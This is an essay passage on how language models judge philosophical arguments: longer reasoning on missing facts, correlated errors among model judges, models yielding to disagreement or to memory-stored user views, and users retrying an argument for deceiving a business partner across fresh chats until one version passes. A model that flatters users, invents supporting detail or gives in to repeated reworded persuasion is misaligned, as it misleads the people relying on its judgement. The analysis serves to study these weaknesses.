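Longer reasoning is least useful when the model lacks the facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. For most of the models, more reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy, and some gave more wrong answers. When GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens on one set of questions, its share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points.

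In one example, the open model gpt-oss-20b had to give the year in which someone received an honour. It declined to answer after a little reasoning, but with more reasoning it invented details to support a wrong answer, going from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005".

Zhao, Hooi and Ng interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. In a set of responses that ended in a wrong answer, that answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. The high-effort reasoning was several times longer, so the wrong answer probably didn't appear any sooner in absolute terms. But the model wrote much more after it, and often repeated it.

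A philosopher who waits a month may forget part of their first attempt, but a model that keeps reasoning still has its first guess in its context. So more reasoning and a fresh reading can have opposite effects in a model. The evidence for this is limited because it comes mainly from the written reasoning of one fairly small model. On the same set of questions, 95% of that model's additional wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined to answer, so it may have become more likely to guess rather than more likely to stick with its guesses.

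There is also a mathematical reason why reasoning can't replace missing facts. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from the question. The model's reply depends only on the question, its weights and chance, so it can't contain more information about the birthday than the weights do. Zhao, Hooi and Ng write this as an inequality, given here in slightly simplified notation:

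I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

A reply can't reveal more about the correct answer than the trained model itself does to someone who already knows the question. More reasoning can bring the reply closer to that limit, but never above it.

A search tool removes this limit. On questions about hard-to-find facts, GPT-5 mini with search went from 41.2% to 53.0% correct as it reasoned more, and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, almost twenty times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and raised its share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

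A model can often find a mistake in an argument more easily than an outside fact such as a stranger's birthday, because the argument is in front of it. If the user shifts from one meaning of "nothing wrong" to another, the model could notice with enough reasoning. But it can't work out by reasoning whether the two business partners really agreed to let each other bluff. Step 3 is harder to classify. It seems to be a matter for reasoning alone, because no document or experiment could settle it, but philosophers have reasoned about it for decades without settling it.

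### Three days on a proof

A model often lacks time because whoever deploys it chose to give it little. In November 2026, The Quantum Insider reported that an AI system had found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. Someone could also give a model three days to work on the six steps about error theory.

The result might be much less useful. A system looking for a proof can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail, because proofs can be checked reliably. The program Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows. More time allows more attempts, and the checker rarely accepts a bad one.

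In ethics, making more attempts can make a model more likely to accept a bad argument. Suppose a model spends three days looking for arguments that it is fine to deceive the business partner, and finds 50, all flawed. If its checking misses each flaw 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one argument passes is about 99.5% (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>). If it misses one flaw in a million, the chance is about 0.005%. With the weaker checker, a long search will almost always produce an apparently flawless argument, even for a false conclusion, so finding one is almost no evidence that the conclusion is true.

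A long search for objections has a similar problem, because a fallible checker will eventually mistakenly find a flaw even in a sound argument. So three days of searching only for objections may be less useful than an hour spent on the best case for each side.

If somebody translated the six steps into Lean's formal language, Lean could still confirm that step 4 follows from the first three. But it wouldn't check whether step 3 is true, and the translator would have to choose one meaning of "wrong", which could introduce an error.

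### Leaving the question open

A model that has to reply at once can still say "I will not settle this now", so that failing to find a mistake doesn't count as agreement. But postponing judgment doesn't add any checking, so it can't raise the scrutiny ratio the way reflection can.

The model also doesn't need to postpone its verdict to allow for what reflection might reveal. In the illustrative example at the start of this section, the conclusion had a probability of 20% after the quick check. Suppose a longer look would never reject an argument for a true conclusion that had passed the quick check. It would then find a flaw 60% of the time, in which case the conclusion would be false. The other 40% of the time it would find nothing, and the probability would rise to 50%. The average of 0% and 50%, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is the 20% the model already has. The model can therefore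 tell the user that the conclusion is probably false and that a longer look might change this estimate.

A philosopher who says "not now" may be promising to come back to the question. A model in an ordinary chat can keep that promise only if someone restarts the work and a lasting record shows that the question is still open. It is more accurate for the model to state its current confidence and what would change it. If the model has a search tool or can reason for longer, it may not need to postpone the question.

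Postponing can also become a way to avoid changing one's mind. Leaving a question open usually means continuing to act on the old view, so a reasoner who postpones every unwelcome argument never has to give up a view. Hume considers a similar rule, that nobody should accept refined or elaborate reasoning. He objects that it would put an end to all science and philosophy, and that the case for the rule is itself refined reasoning. He thinks a true sceptic should be as cautious about their doubts as about their convictions.

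A model can apply this by asking whether it would also put off judging an equally good argument for something it already believes. If it would accept that argument on the spot, lack of time isn't its real reason for waiting. In the error theory conversation, it could say that it can't refute step 3 but doesn't accept it yet, and that it first wants to see how error theorists answer the objection about reasons for belief. The user, who knows those answers, can then supply them.

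## Consulting others who could spot the mistake

A philosopher who finds no mistake in the six steps about moral error theory can ask a colleague to look at them. The colleague may notice one, such as the shift between two senses of "nothing wrong", and the philosopher can then check whether the objection is correct. If the colleague finds no mistake either, the philosopher has somewhat more reason to think the argument is sound.

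Both benefits depend on the two people missing different mistakes. A colleague who trained with the same teachers and overlooks the same things adds little. In an ordinary chat, a model has nobody to ask except the user, who wants it to agree. Some developers let it consult other models, but those may miss the same mistakes.

### How many judges a panel is worth

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries. If each member is right more often than not, and the members make their mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows, with its accuracy approaching certainty. Real judges' mistakes are rarely independent. The correlation of their errors, r, measures this dependence, from 0 if one judge's mistakes give no clue to another's to 1 if they always make the same mistakes.

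A panel of n judges is worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from averaging the judges' errors. If n independent judges make errors of the same typical size, the variance of their average error is one nth of a single judge's. A correlation of r between their errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1) × r, because shared errors don't cancel out. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average error would have the same variance.

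Three judges with r = 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent judges, and three with r = 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Each added judge helps less than the last because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, so at r = 0.2 even a thousand judges are worth fewer than five independent ones.

### Shared mistakes among models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. But some wrong options are tempting to everyone, so the 60% doesn't show that models share more mistakes than people do.

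Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compares models with people indirectly. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes had already been decided. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

That contrast is probably overstated. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, even if neither had influenced the other or reasoned badly. The human range also comes from a 2014 study rather than from people answering the same 568 questions.

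Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tests the task closest to checking a step in an argument. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote should have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Having the models write out their reasoning first made their errors slightly more alike.

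Kohli estimates that the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges on the main set of sentences, and that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets. This comparison favours people, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct. But the models did no better on a separate task with fixed answers, where the nine were worth 2.0 judges.

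In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested more recent models on choosing the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The researchers also built ten judges by giving each of five small open models two prompts.

| Panel | Task | Error correlation | Effective number |
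|---|---|---|---|
| 3 models from 2024–25 | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 3 leading models from 2026 | Choosing the better reply | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 9 models from seven families | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 judges built from five small models | Choosing the better reply | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The last row shows why independence isn't enough. On a set of pairs that both panels judged, the ten small judges' majority vote was right 60% of the time, counting ties as wrong, while the three leading models' vote was right 93% of the time. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how many errors they make.

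None of these studies tests philosophical argument, and the nearest evidence is about models' philosophical opinions. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the philosopher David Freeborn gave several models a questionnaire designed for professional philosophers, and the models often agreed on questions that divide philosophers. Shared opinions don't prove shared mistakes. But if models all favour the same view of step 3, the premise that no reasons apply to everybody regardless of what they want, they are unlikely to give each other the best objections to that view.

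Asking one model to play several philosophers may not solve the problem. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave models the profiles of 277 real philosophers and had the models answer as each one. The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' imitations. The models tended to give specialists in the same field similar answers, so a simulated panel of metaethicists might agree about step 3 when a real one wouldn't.

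Models may also be of limited use for settling questions that divide people. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared models' labels with human annotators' on 14 questions. The two questions that divided the annotators most were among the three on which models agreed with them least. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since a model can't agree with both sides.

### What a second check adds

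The scrutiny ratio shows how much a peer's failure to find a flaw is worth. It depends on how often two checkers both accept an argument they should reject. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models judging the same false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

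The reasoner in the earlier illustration passes 90% of arguments for true conclusions and 10% of those for false ones, so when they find no flaw, the conclusion's probability rises from 1% to 8.3%. Suppose a second, equally good reasoner also checks the argument, and r is the same for both kinds of argument. The table shows how the probability changes if the second reasoner finds no flaw either.

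| Error correlation | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches | Scrutiny ratio when both find no flaw | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 81 | 45.0% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 29.6 | 23.0% |
| 0.56 | 40% | 14.2 | 12.6% |
| 0.77 | 21% | 11.1 | 10.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 9 | 8.3% |

A model that consults a very similar model, which finds no flaw in the argument, should therefore discount the argument almost as heavily as before. If it treated the second check as independent, it would assign the conclusion a probability of 45% when the right figure might be 10% or 13%.

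A weaker checker with different blind spots can be more useful. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Suppose the second checker in the same illustrative example is much worse, passing 40% of arguments for false conclusions, but has a correlation of 0.07 with the first. It would catch about half of the first checker's misses, and the posterior would be 14.1%, slightly higher than with a second checker that is as good as the first but has a correlation of 0.56 with it.

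Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee such a difference. Gorbett and colleagues estimated models' verdicts on true and false claims from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

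It also matters whether the checkers explain their objections or only vote. If one of five notices the ambiguity in step 6 and the other four don't, a majority vote will pass the argument. If that checker explains the ambiguity, the others can look at step 6 again, and people often recognise a logical slip more easily than they find it. This works less well for disputed premises, because models can accept bad objections too, as Drucker and Mahowald's experiment suggests.

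### How models respond to disagreement

Even independent peers help only if the model gives their views sensible weight. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) studied how disagreement changes eight models' answers to 78 moral dilemmas, including whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. Each model first answered on a seven-point scale. They then changed one feature of the disagreement at a time and measured how the probability of each of the seven answers shifted.

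The first study varied how far the opposing view was from the model's own. Each model saw its earlier answer and an argument for a different position. In six of the eight models, the average answer moved 31% to 50% of the way towards a position one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards one at least four points away. Qwen-2.5 moved about the same fraction at any distance, and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved further when the position was distant. Differences in the arguments' persuasiveness explained little of the pattern, and the pattern didn't clearly appear on a small set of factual questions.

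Wang and Koch point out that a view far from a model's own isn't necessarily wrong, so this habit keeps the model's position stable but may also make it reject a good correction. Still, a reasoner who is nearly certain that a conclusion is false should usually remain doubtful after one argument for it. The experiment can't distinguish this kind of doubt from stubbornness, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers to compare the models' answers with.

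In the second study, the researchers took a position that the model hadn't favoured and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o switched to the position 91% of the time when the prompt called it the model's own previous answer, 44% when it called it the user's, and 17% when it called it another AI's. Newer models were much less affected. GPT-5.4 switched 13%, 11% and 8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched 19%, 12% and 7%. The word "your" accounted for most of the difference between calling the position the model's own answer and describing it neutrally.

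Wording also affected GPT-5.4, which switched 12% of the time when the planted position appeared as a memory of its own answer and 85% when the prompt told it to consider the position, perhaps because it took this as an instruction to adopt the position. After a model had switched, the researchers argued for its original answer. Seven of the models kept between 26% and 47% of the planted positions, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%.

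This is close to the wrong order of trust for catching mistakes. A model's earlier answer probably shares most of the errors in its current one, so it is the least useful second opinion of the three. Another AI's answer may be a little more independent, and a well-informed person's may be more independent still. In this experiment, the model had never given the answer that the prompt attributed to it.

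The third study added group pressure. One copy of a model gave its answer, read arguments from three other copies and answered again. The researchers had assigned positions to the other copies, so that between zero and three of them opposed the first copy. The study included seven models, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The two less capable models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, became less confident with each additional copy that disagreed with them. The five more capable models became more confident in their first answer on average, even when two copies disagreed and only one agreed. When all three disagreed, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max became less confident on average, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini did not.

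Wang and Koch also counted how often the probability of the first answer ended up below 50%. For the more capable models, this happened in 7.3% of trials with one ally and two opponents, and in 41.5% with three opponents. For the less capable models, the figures were 69.1% and 91.5%. The comparison is rough because the more capable models were also mostly newer, and the less capable group had only two models.

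The researchers had assigned the positions, so the number of copies on each side was no evidence about who was right, although the copies' arguments could be. Even if the copies had chosen freely, they would probably have shared most of their errors, and three of them agreeing would have been barely stronger evidence than one. Agreement among independent peers is evidence, so Wang and Koch go too far when they say that headcount isn't evidence at all, but their claim is nearly true of copies. A model that holds out against two copies of itself but gives in to three is therefore reacting to a difference that should hardly matter.

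### The philosopher's peers

Philosophers share mistakes too. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the top of the range that Spiro cites for forecasters, a seminar of 20 would be worth about three independent judges. Most of the seminar's benefit would then come from the first few people who think differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers consider moral dilemmas affects their judgements, so discussing the cases in one order may bias everyone in the seminar in the same direction.

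Good figures on how often referees agree about philosophy papers are hard to find, and a high rate would be difficult to interpret. Two referees may both recommend a paper because its argument works, or because they learned to admire the same kind of argument. A low rate could come from referees who judge independently but can barely tell true conclusions from false ones. Suppose two independent referees each pass 60% of papers with true conclusions and 50% of papers with false ones. They would agree only about half the time, and two favourable reports together would have a scrutiny ratio of 1.44, far below the 9 of one careful checker.

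Editors could learn more by sending both referees papers with planted mistakes and recording whether they miss the same ones. This would work for a hidden change of meaning, but not for step 3, because nobody can plant a false metaethical premise without knowing which premises are false. A favourable report also doesn't show that the referee accepts the conclusion, since referees can recommend papers they disagree with.

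The evidence on what philosophers believe is better. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 questions. Freeborn later gave the same questionnaire to models, which disagreed with each other much less than the philosophers did. The philosophers' disagreement is useful to someone looking for a mistake, because people who give incompatible answers can't all be making the same error, and each side has a reason to look for flaws in the other's arguments.

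But philosophers' views come in clusters. Shi and Haupt note that those who think everything is physical also tend to be atheists and naturalists. Naturalists, roughly, want philosophy to fit the scientific picture of the world, and they often find objective reasons puzzling, so a naturalist who asks like-minded colleagues about step 3 may hear that it is fine. Someone in a different cluster, such as a theist who thinks moral reasons come from God, could give a much more useful answer.

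Shared training narrows the range further. About half of the survey's respondents were in North America. The first PhilPapers survey covered 931 philosophers from 99 departments in Australia, New Zealand, North America and Europe (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). The surveys reached mainly people who work in English, so the profession is probably more varied than its respondents. But a philosopher who publishes in English-language journals will mostly get referees from that group.

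Fashions in philosophy also affect what referees and colleagues notice. If everyone in a generation learned to accept a premise as students, a hundred of them could approve an argument that relies on it. Publication offers some protection because anyone can reply, including people with different training who take up the argument decades later. These critics, whom the author can't choose, are likely to be more independent than the colleagues who read the first draft. But much of this criticism comes after the author has made up their mind.

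Language models could make philosophers' errors more alike. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), the philosopher Dan Kaufman writes that philosophers on social media have spent the past year discussing colleagues who use AI in their research. If many authors and referees test arguments on the same few models, they may all overlook the errors those models fail to detect.

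Spiro looked for this kind of influence among forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but the crowd's general movement towards the truth could explain the shift. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it doesn't rule out some influence.

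### Remembering what others have already said

A model has a large advantage over most philosophers because it has learned from a vast amount of text, including many published objections to well-known arguments. If asked about step 3, it can bring up the reply about reasons for belief and the error theorists' answers to it within seconds. A philosopher who works on another subject might need a week in the library or a colleague's help to find them. With a search tool, the model can also find papers that appeared after its training.

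For a familiar argument, the published objections can replace much of what a model would gain from consultation. A colleague who specialises in metaethics would probably start with the same objections. People who disagreed with each other wrote them in different decades, so the literature provides a more varied check than several copies of one model would. The model can also learn from the literature that specialists still disagree about step 3, which is probably what it would learn from asking three of them directly.

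The model still has to judge alone whether an objection succeeds, and it may share the literature's mistakes. Spiro found that models' forecasting biases varied across five subjects in much the same way as people's had before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. Five subjects are too few to establish this, but a model that learned metaethics from philosophers could well have picked up their blind spots along with their objections.

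Recall can also be wrong. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without search. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the factual correctness of its free-text answers. The answers usually sounded relevant, but only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rules or didn't exist.

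Models probably reproduce English-language metaethics more accurately than Colombian law, because their training text contains more of it. A false reference also does less harm in philosophy than in law. A statute that doesn't exist can't decide a case, but a misattributed or invented objection may still be a good one. The harm is greater if the model produces only the claim that philosophers have refuted step 3, because the user then has no objection to examine and must trust that a refutation exists.

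Recall helps least when an argument is new, because nobody has published an objection to it. Finding no objection in memory or through search is then little evidence that the argument is sound. A philosopher's colleagues can still read the argument and may catch a mistake because they think differently. Copies of a model can read it too, but they are likely to miss the same mistakes. The lack of independent peers therefore hurts the model most when an argument is new.

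Old arguments can be hard to recognise in a new form. Suppose the user never mentions morality, but says that the rules of business, like the rules of chess, give reasons only to people who want to play. The business partner wants to play and the user doesn't, so the user claims to have no reason to be honest. This is step 3 applied to one kind of rule. A model that doesn't notice this may fail to recall the objections it already knows. It could guard against this by restating the argument in general terms before searching its memory or the web.

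The opposite mistake is to treat a new argument as an old one. Suppose the user changes step 3 to "No reasons *for action* apply to everyone regardless of what they want." The standard reply about reasons for belief no longer contradicts the premise, because a reason to believe something isn't a reason for action. The reply may still make the premise less plausible by analogy, but a model would be wrong to present it as a refutation.

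A user who knows the literature can make such changes on purpose, one for each standard objection. To check for this, the model can find the exact premise that a remembered objection denies and see whether the user's argument still contains it. If the objection no longer applies, the model can't rely on other people's scrutiny of that point and should trust the new premise only as far as its own examination supports.

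## Starting afresh while the other party remembers

Suppose the user who wants to deceive a business partner fails to persuade a philosopher in March, then returns in April with the version about the rules of business and the rules of chess. A philosopher who remembers March can see that the new version depends on step 3, the premise that no reasons apply to everybody regardless of what they want. The philosopher can reuse the reply they worked out then, and knows this person has tried before. A model without stored memory receives the April argument as if it were the user's first.

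Remembering past mistakes also helps. A philosopher who was once sure of an argument and later found its flaw knows how convincing a bad argument of that kind can feel. After several such cases, they can roughly estimate their own scrutiny ratio. A model's training text may include tests of earlier models, but the model has no record of which arguments misled it last week.

Reputation also protects the philosopher, because a colleague who knowingly gives them a bad argument may not be taken seriously next time. An anonymous user who does this to a model can open a new chat, where the model won't remember it. Software can provide a simple substitute for reputation. In the game studied in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents can receive a summary of how truthful each neighbour has been.

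Human memory is selective, though. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) analyses a person who recalls only some of the evidence they have seen and reasons correctly from what they recall. Another party can make extreme beliefs on one side more likely by making the evidence for that side easier to recall, although this can backfire. A philosopher who repeatedly hears one vivid example may give it too much weight.

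### Twenty attempts at one model

The reasoner in the earlier illustrations passes 90% of arguments for true conclusions and 10% of those for false ones. Suppose a user writes up to twenty versions of an argument for a false conclusion and tries each in a new conversation, stopping when one passes. If the attempts are independent, all twenty fail about 12% of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>), so one passes about 88% of the time. If the conclusion is true, one passes almost every time. The scrutiny ratio for the version that passes is about 1 ÷ 0.88, or 1.1.

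The table gives the same illustrative calculation for other numbers of attempts, with a prior probability of 1% and no other selection.

| Versions the user is willing to try | Chance that a false conclusion gets through | Scrutiny ratio | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.2 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 | 1.1% |

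The model checks the twentieth version of an argument as carefully as the first, but false conclusions take up more conversations. With a limit of twenty, the user uses an average of about 1.1 conversations for a true conclusion and 8.8 for a false one. A model that could be in any of these conversations is therefore about eight times as likely to be given the argument if its conclusion is false. This cancels most of the factor of 9 that the model's own check provides.

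A philosopher who remembers the earlier attempts can judge the conclusion much better, because rejecting an argument is evidence against its conclusion. If the philosopher rejects 10% of arguments for true conclusions and 90% of arguments for false ones, and the attempts are independent, one earlier rejection exactly offsets a later acceptance: (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 1. Nineteen rejections and one acceptance would count overwhelmingly against the conclusion.

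Attempts on one model are not fully independent, because every conversation uses the same weights and the versions of the argument usually share premises. If the wording made no difference, twenty attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one, and the scrutiny ratio would stay at 9.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose the model always spots half of all flaws, however the user words the argument, and misses each of the others 20% of the time. It still misses 10% on average, but at least one of twenty versions now succeeds about 49% of the time, so the ratio is about 2. Dependence also weakens the philosopher's evidence, since nineteen rejections of nearly the same argument may be little more informative than one. However, a user who learns from each rejection could succeed more often than in this example.

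### Allowing for failures nobody mentions

*Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) analyses what a listener should do when a persuader can hide failed attempts. In one example, a girl who wants to go to a party tells her parents that Ann and Susan are allowed to go. Her parents may suspect that she also asked other friends and left out the ones who have to stay at home.

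In a mathematical model of persuasion, each search for a favourable argument takes the persuader effort. The persuader can hide failed searches but can't make up an argument they didn't find. The listener doesn't know how many searches there were, but does know how much the persuader stands to gain. If each argument is informative enough, the listener can still learn something by demanding several. Favourable arguments are harder to find for a false claim, so a persuader making one is more likely to give up before finding enough.

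The more the persuader has to gain, or the less effort each attempt takes, the more arguments the listener should demand. If the persuader can present only a limited number of arguments and has enough to gain, none of them should persuade the listener.

A user can easily try again in a new chat. By this reasoning, a single apparently flawless argument should count for less when the user has a lot to gain from the model's agreement. A model often can't tell how much a user has to gain, but the request may indicate it. A student who wants to understand error theory gains little from the model's agreement, while someone who wants permission for a particular lie may gain a lot. However, Felgenhauer and Schulte assume that each attempt produces independent evidence, which rewordings of one argument don't.

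### What stands in for memory

Retraining gives a model a slow substitute for memory. If developers notice that a model keeps accepting a type of bad argument, they can train the next version to resist it. Models from 2026 withstand pressure better than those from 2025. But the new version still has no record of which users have already tried the argument. The training could also make it reject good arguments that resemble the bad one.

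Stored user memory works faster. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity have it, as does Gemini for people with a personal account who keep its activity setting on (Vonk, 2026, *Which AI assistant?*). In June, OpenAI began to introduce a new version for ChatGPT, starting with paying users in the United States (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*).

The stored notes are for the user's benefit, and the user has a lot of control over them. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* describes a summary that users can read and change. In March, Google also launched a tool that imports memories from rival assistants. Such a record contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant" (Gaertner, 2026, *A Durable Synthesis of You*). It is therefore a poor guide to how often a user has tried an argument, especially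 if the user would rather keep that from the model.

Agents can keep notes, but doubts tend to disappear from them. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had models compress sets of notes into a few words and checked whether 60 uncertain claims still looked uncertain afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt 14.4% of the time when it was in brackets and 30.3% when it was in a separate labelled field, such as "certainty: rumour". Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it 40.8% and 56.1% of the time, respectively. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help.

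Kwon set very tight word limits, so ordinary notes probably lose less. But a summary could similarly shorten "found no flaw in step 3 but still doubts it" to "found no flaw in step 3", and a later conversation may then start from a concession the model never made.

### Steadier or more agreeable

Memory can make a reasoner more consistent. According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, developers gave agents memory partly to keep them working towards their original goals. In *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026), which simulates people rather than models, a longer memory of their own past statements anchors people's opinions.

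Consumer products, however, mostly store facts about the user, and experiments have repeatedly found that this makes models more agreeable. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user defended the wrong answer to a moral question whose right answer is widely accepted, then had the model answer the question. GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation in its context, and 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% of the time when it had notes from three commercial memory systems instead. On scientific questions, the rate was no higher than 4% with any of the memory systems.

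The main cause was that the systems' notes often recorded the user's opinion and left out the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the system behind the 41.2% figure, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported the user or argued back. If the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, the figure fell to 6.9%.

Stored opinions also helped when they were correct. The figures below cover moral questions after conversations with a supportive assistant, and the ratios are calculated from the results.

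| What the model had from the earlier conversation | Adopted the user's view when it was wrong | Adopted it when it was right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 15.5% | 72.3% | 4.7 |
| Notes from Mem0 | 43.7% | 86.7% | 2.0 |
| Notes from MemOS | 43.7% | 87.0% | 2.0 |

The notes made the model more willing to adopt any view the user held, so its agreement was less informative. The figures for correct views are less certain because they cover only questions the model first answered wrongly. Bensal and colleagues also replaced Mem0's notes with a summary that covered both sides of the conversation. With the summary, the model abandoned 12.8% of its correct moral answers, down from 41.0% with the notes, and did slightly better on a separate recall test.

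*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher failure rates. The researchers gave 18 models stored beliefs about a user, followed by questions that called for a neutral answer. The median model failed on 97.8% of the questions, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers searched for difficult cases and counted a question as failed if at least one of three replies was bad. If the three replies were independent, GPT-5.2's 59% would correspond to a failure rate of about 26% per reply.

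Filtering out less relevant memories lowered the average failure rate, from 88% to 14% with the strictest filter. But that filter raised the failure rate on questions that needed the memories from 20% to 97%.

Evidence from real users is more mixed. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from 38 people and tested how readily models approved of the user's behaviour when giving personal advice. Adding a memory profile of the user increased this approval by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1.

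Stored preferences can affect actions too. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that notes about traits such as impatience or a taste for risk changed the settings agents chose for unrelated tasks, with all eight models they tested.

No model in these experiments had notes on arguments it had already examined, the part of a philosopher's memory that would help most against a persistent user. Such notes could record the argument in general terms, the mistake the model found and how sure it was. A note recording only that the user believes in error theory would probably push the model towards agreement.

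A record of the model's views would also have to be accurate, because Wang and Koch found that models sometimes adopt a position that a prompt falsely attributes to them.

### When forgetting helps

If a model accepts all six steps in one conversation, the next user talks to a model that hasn't accepted them. A philosopher who accepts them may publish a defence, teach it to students and become known for it. Psychologists have found that people defend positions they have committed to, so pride could keep the philosopher attached to a bad conclusion for decades.

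Suppose a philosopher meets one new flawed argument a year, and each has a 10% chance of fooling them. After twenty years, there is an 88% chance that at least one has fooled them, and a philosopher who never reconsiders will still believe its conclusion. A model with the same error rate is fooled just as often, but it starts each conversation without its earlier mistakes.

A stored conclusion can also keep an agent from discovering that it is wrong. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets no response from an online service several times and notes that the service has failed. In later sessions it avoids the service, so it never finds out that the problem was temporary. The paper proposes storing several possible explanations with their probabilities and updating them as new evidence arrives. A philosopher who settled a question years ago and so stopped reading critics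 has a similar problem.

Changing the subject may not undo a mistake. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), researchers persuaded agents to change their stance on a controversial claim, then asked again after eight unrelated exchanges. Some changes lasted and others faded, depending on the model and the kind of persuasion. A new conversation without stored memory starts with none of the earlier conversation.

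But forgetting removes good corrections too. If a user shows the model a real mistake in its reasoning about step 3, the next user gets the uncorrected reasoning. Forgetting also doesn't fix mistakes in the weights, which affect every conversation until the developer releases a new version.

### Allowing for attempts the model can't remember

A model can take earlier attempts into account without remembering them, as long as it has some idea of how common they are. Suppose that 80% of senders try an argument once and 20% try up to twenty independent versions, whether the conclusion is true or false. With the same checker as before, and counting every conversation, an accepted argument multiplies the odds that its conclusion is true by about 3.6. A conclusion with a prior probability of 1% rises to 3.5%, compared with 8.3% if everyone tried only once. The persistent senders account for about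 69% of the false conclusions that the model accepts.

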